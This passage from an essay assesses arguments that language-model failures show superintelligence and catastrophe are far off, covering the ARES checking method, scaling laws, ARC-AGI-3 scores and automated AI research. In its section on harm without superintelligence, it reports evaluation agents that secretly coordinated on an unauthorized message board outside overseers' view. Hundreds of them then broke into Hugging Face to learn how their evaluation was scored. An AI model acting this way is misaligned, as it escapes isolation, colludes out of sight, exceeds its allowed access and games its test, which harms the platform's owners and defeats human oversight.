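The doubt about SG carries over to C6. An exact calculation would have to cover every combination of earlier claims that ARES might keep, and with 20 uncertain claims there are 2^20, or more than a million. Random runs give a good approximation. For *m* steps, a margin of error ε and a permitted chance of failure δ, the number of runs needed is

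*N* ≥ ln(2*m*/δ) / (2ε²)

For ten steps, a margin of 0.1 and a 10% chance of failure, this comes to 265 runs. This bound is the "guarantee" in the paper's title, and it covers only the error from using a limited number of runs. If the LLM wrongly marks a step as valid, more runs will give a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

On artificial chains like the one above, with GPT-4o-mini making the estimates, ARES reached an average F1 of 0.90, against 0.63 for the judge. It stayed at 0.89 or higher on chains of up to 50 steps, where the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. But the researchers had designed these chains to contain errors that spread. On PRMBench, a benchmark of more ordinary reasoning, ARES scored 0.640 and the judge 0.643. On another, DeltaBench, ARES scored 0.708 and a simpler method 0.699, a difference well within the margin of error. When a smaller model, Qwen3-4B,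 replaced GPT-4o-mini, at least one other method outscored ARES on three of the four datasets.

Weiqiu You and colleagues explain that errors spread less in the ordinary benchmarks and that the people who labelled them did not always mark the later steps as wrong. The labelling could hide some of ARES's advantage, since ARES would lose marks for rejecting a step that rests on a mistake. The method's usefulness is also limited, because it needs many more LLM calls than a single judge does, and the extra calls are worthwhile only where errors spread.

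## From limits to doubts about superintelligence and catastrophe

Critics of language models often argue that because the models fail at easy things, superintelligence can't be close and warnings of catastrophe are premature. Rao has written a good deal about the models' mistakes, but that conclusion doesn't appear in his July 2020 essay or in the published summaries of his other newsletter issues. The summaries in his newsletter archive and on Reletter don't mention superintelligence or human extinction, and the closest they come is his joke about a film in which AI fights people.

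They also don't mention the AI companies' calls to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made such a call in September 2026, after the last of Rao's dated newsletter issues. Nor do they cover licensing for AI developers or SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Rao may have discussed all of this on X, but we can't infer his views on it from his general dislike of hype.

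A few remarks in the July 2020 essay bear on the question indirectly. Rao's low opinion of futurists is a reason to ignore their excitement, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. His objection to treating GPT-3 as autonomous was about the models of the day. He also expected scientific progress to remove many of the limits, whereas the forecast depends on those limits lasting.

### The argument in four steps

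Written out, the argument from limits goes like this:

1. Current models fail at tasks that people find easy.
2. These failures are built into the method, so more of the same won't remove them.
3. Therefore superintelligence is not near.
4. Therefore catastrophe is not near.

Rao states the first step, about GPT-3, using string reversal as his example. The other three steps come from other people. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for the second since before GPT-3 came out. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, accepts a stronger claim than the third but, as his title suggests, does not take the fourth step.

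It matters that the steps form a chain. Suppose someone is 95% sure of the first step, 60% sure of the second if the first is true, 70% sure that the third follows from those two, and 50% sure that the fourth follows from the third. The chance that the whole argument works is then

0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.2

These numbers are only an illustration, and 20% is not the probability that catastrophe is far off, since catastrophe could be far off for some other reason. But someone who finds every step fairly plausible may still have little reason to rely on the conclusion. ARES, the checking method Rao helped develop, carries doubt forward from step to step in much the same way.

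### The case that scale removes failures

In 2020 the main objection to the second step was that larger models made fewer mistakes, and did so predictably. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), that if a model has enough training text and computing power, its loss falls with its number of parameters *N* roughly as

loss ∝ *N*^(−0.076)

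Increasing a model's parameters tenfold multiplies its loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a seemingly modest reduction of 16%. Gwern argued in his essay on the scaling hypothesis that the last improvements are the most valuable. A model learns spelling and grammar early, so its later gains have to come from knowledge and reasoning.

Small gains in per-token accuracy can also produce sudden jumps in task success. If a task requires five correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each one right half the time completes it in 0.5^5, or about 3%, of attempts. A model that gets each one right 90% of the time succeeds in 59% of attempts. Someone who tested only the weaker model might easily conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

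The blogger Scott Alexander took up the argument in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs* (2022). Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 got wrong, such as where your clothes are if you left them at the dry cleaner's and haven't collected them. GPT-3 got many of these right. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis then published new questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and a later version answered many of those correctly. Alexander expected this to continue. He bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 an image generator would follow prompts such as one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. He claimed victory after three months, withdrew the claim when readers objected to his marking, and won in 2025.

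Marcus's side had a reasonable answer, which is that the new models kept making new mistakes. Correct answers to the old questions might also reflect contamination. This answer is right as far as it goes, but a steady supply of failures is weak evidence of a permanent limit. Suppose a model fails at only 1% of the tasks that people find easy. A critic who tries 500 of them will find at least one failure with probability

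1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

This cherry-picks failures rather than successes, so the critic will nearly always have a new example to post, even if the failure rate has fallen from 30% to 1%. Finding out whether newer models fail less often requires choosing the tasks in advance and testing successive models on all of them.

By the same arithmetic, rare failures can still be serious. An agent (a model that takes actions on its own) might need 500 steps to finish a job. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent can't recover from a mistake, it will finish fewer than 1% of its jobs.

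The words "the method" also raise a difficulty, because developers now do more than train larger models to predict text. They give models much more training after that stage than GPT-3 got, let them reason at length before answering, and give them tools. A model that can write and run a line of code can reverse a string without having learned how its tokens are spelled. So Alexander was right that the mistakes would go away, but size wasn't the only reason. A critic who said that enlarging GPT-3 would never be enough might still be right, but it is much harder to maintain that the failures of 2020 were unavoidable in anything developers could make from a language model.

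### ARC-AGI-3 and the Riemann hypothesis

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are close to the test needed to examine this dispute, because their designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score also depends on how many actions this takes. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%.

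In November, eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC Prize verified the 100% score, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The 100% score shows that a system built around this model can learn unfamiliar games as well as the benchmark can measure. The 70.3% score is a better guide to how the model does without a setup fitted to it. That score is consistent with the first step of the argument, since people still find these games easier. But both scores weaken the second step, because anyone who took the March 2026 scores as evidence of a built-in limit would have been proved wrong before the end of the year.

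Mathematics has moved even further. In November 2026 an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis states that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood family, lie on a single line. It implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from a smooth estimate by at most roughly √*x* × log *x*.

After this proof, it isn't credible that language models can only rearrange what people have already worked out. The proof also exposes a weakness in the move from the first step to the third. Models haven't developed in the order people tend to expect, with easy tasks before hard ones, so failure at an easy task is weak evidence of how far away a difficult achievement is.

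A sceptic can reply that mathematics is a special case. A computer can often check whether a proof is valid, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. Nobody can check a business strategy or a choice of research topic this way. Superintelligence, as usually defined, would have to be better than people at nearly all intellectual work, including work whose results can't be checked like a proof.

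### Can AI research close the gap?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks that success on checkable problems may be enough. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AIs as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research would then produce so much progress in one year that AIs would match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030. He cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months embedded at Anthropic, as evidence that the acceleration has started.

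Patel opposes the sceptics but agrees with much of what they say about current models. One reader objected that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing of the kind. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He thinks people are "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work.

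If he is right about AI research, the third step fails even if the first two are true. Today's models could have limits that making them larger would never remove, and still help to invent a successor without those limits. The sceptic would have to show that the limits also prevent models from doing AI research.

How much faster research could go depends on the parts that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

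1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI does the coding and analysis ten times faster, and these take up 60% of a project. The whole project goes only about 2.2 times faster, and even if they took no time, it would go only 2.5 times faster. If they take up 95% of the project, it goes 6.9 times faster. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the remaining work consists of. Experiments need time on scarce chips, and someone has to decide which results to believe. On the SPOT benchmark, models from early 2025 did badly at finding errors in papers, and Patel's forecast requires their successors to be much better at it.

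### Harm without superintelligence

The fourth step has a different problem, because it assumes that only a superintelligence could do terrible damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Techdirt linked to a CNN report whose headline mentioned only one intruder, "an OpenAI test model". METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

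None of these agents was superintelligent, but they had what the break-in required: they were good at breaking into computers, numerous, and able to act without a person approving each step. The break-in is a second reason for Rao's 2020 advice to keep a human in the loop, though not one he gave.

People using AI agents have also done more damage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, compared with fewer than seven a day in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI.

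This is enough to reject the fourth step if "catastrophe" just means serious harm, but it is weaker evidence about mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. An attack on a hospital network or a power grid could kill people, but that is far short of ending human control. But a system doesn't have to be better than people at everything to be extremely dangerous, and being better than the defenders at one thing may be enough.

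Newport rejects the idea of superintelligence but is still alarmed, because he thinks belief in it can do harm even if it never arrives. He objects to how a small group of companies pursues AI progress, though not to AI research or progress itself. He has come to favour outside intervention because he thinks the companies' commitment to superintelligence makes them incapable of reforming themselves.

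### A scepticism that allows for strong models

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a better case for doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), because it doesn't depend on current models' mistakes. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this must lead to superintelligence. Their main claim is that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how capable the models are.

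The formula for research speed also illustrates this claim. If a new drug takes ten years and AI shortens four years of laboratory work to a few weeks, the trials and approvals still take the other six. A hospital that buys a better model still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Scoring 100% on a benchmark doesn't shorten any of that, so the results of November 2026 do little to weaken this form of scepticism.

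Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. This is a more careful version of the first two steps of the argument from limits. It allows that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, but still gives a reason to doubt that the same progress will carry over to management or politics. It is also more durable than the claim that models will never reverse a string, but partly because it is hard to test, since people don't agree on how to score open-ended work.

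Their claim about organizations is most convincing for uses that need many people's cooperation. An AI company can adopt its own tools as soon as they work, without persuading outside customers, so Patel could be right about the laboratories while his sceptical reader is right about ordinary offices. Criminals don't wait for approvals either, and the autumn's attackers were using cheap open models and illicitly resold access within months, while their victims still had to budget for better security, install it and train their staff to use it. If institutions are what slows adoption, defence may fall behind attack.

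Although Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have doubts about superintelligence, they urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. For cyberattacks, this would mean getting ordinary organizations to adopt the security practices that, according to the British agency, would have stopped nearly all of the autumn's attacks.
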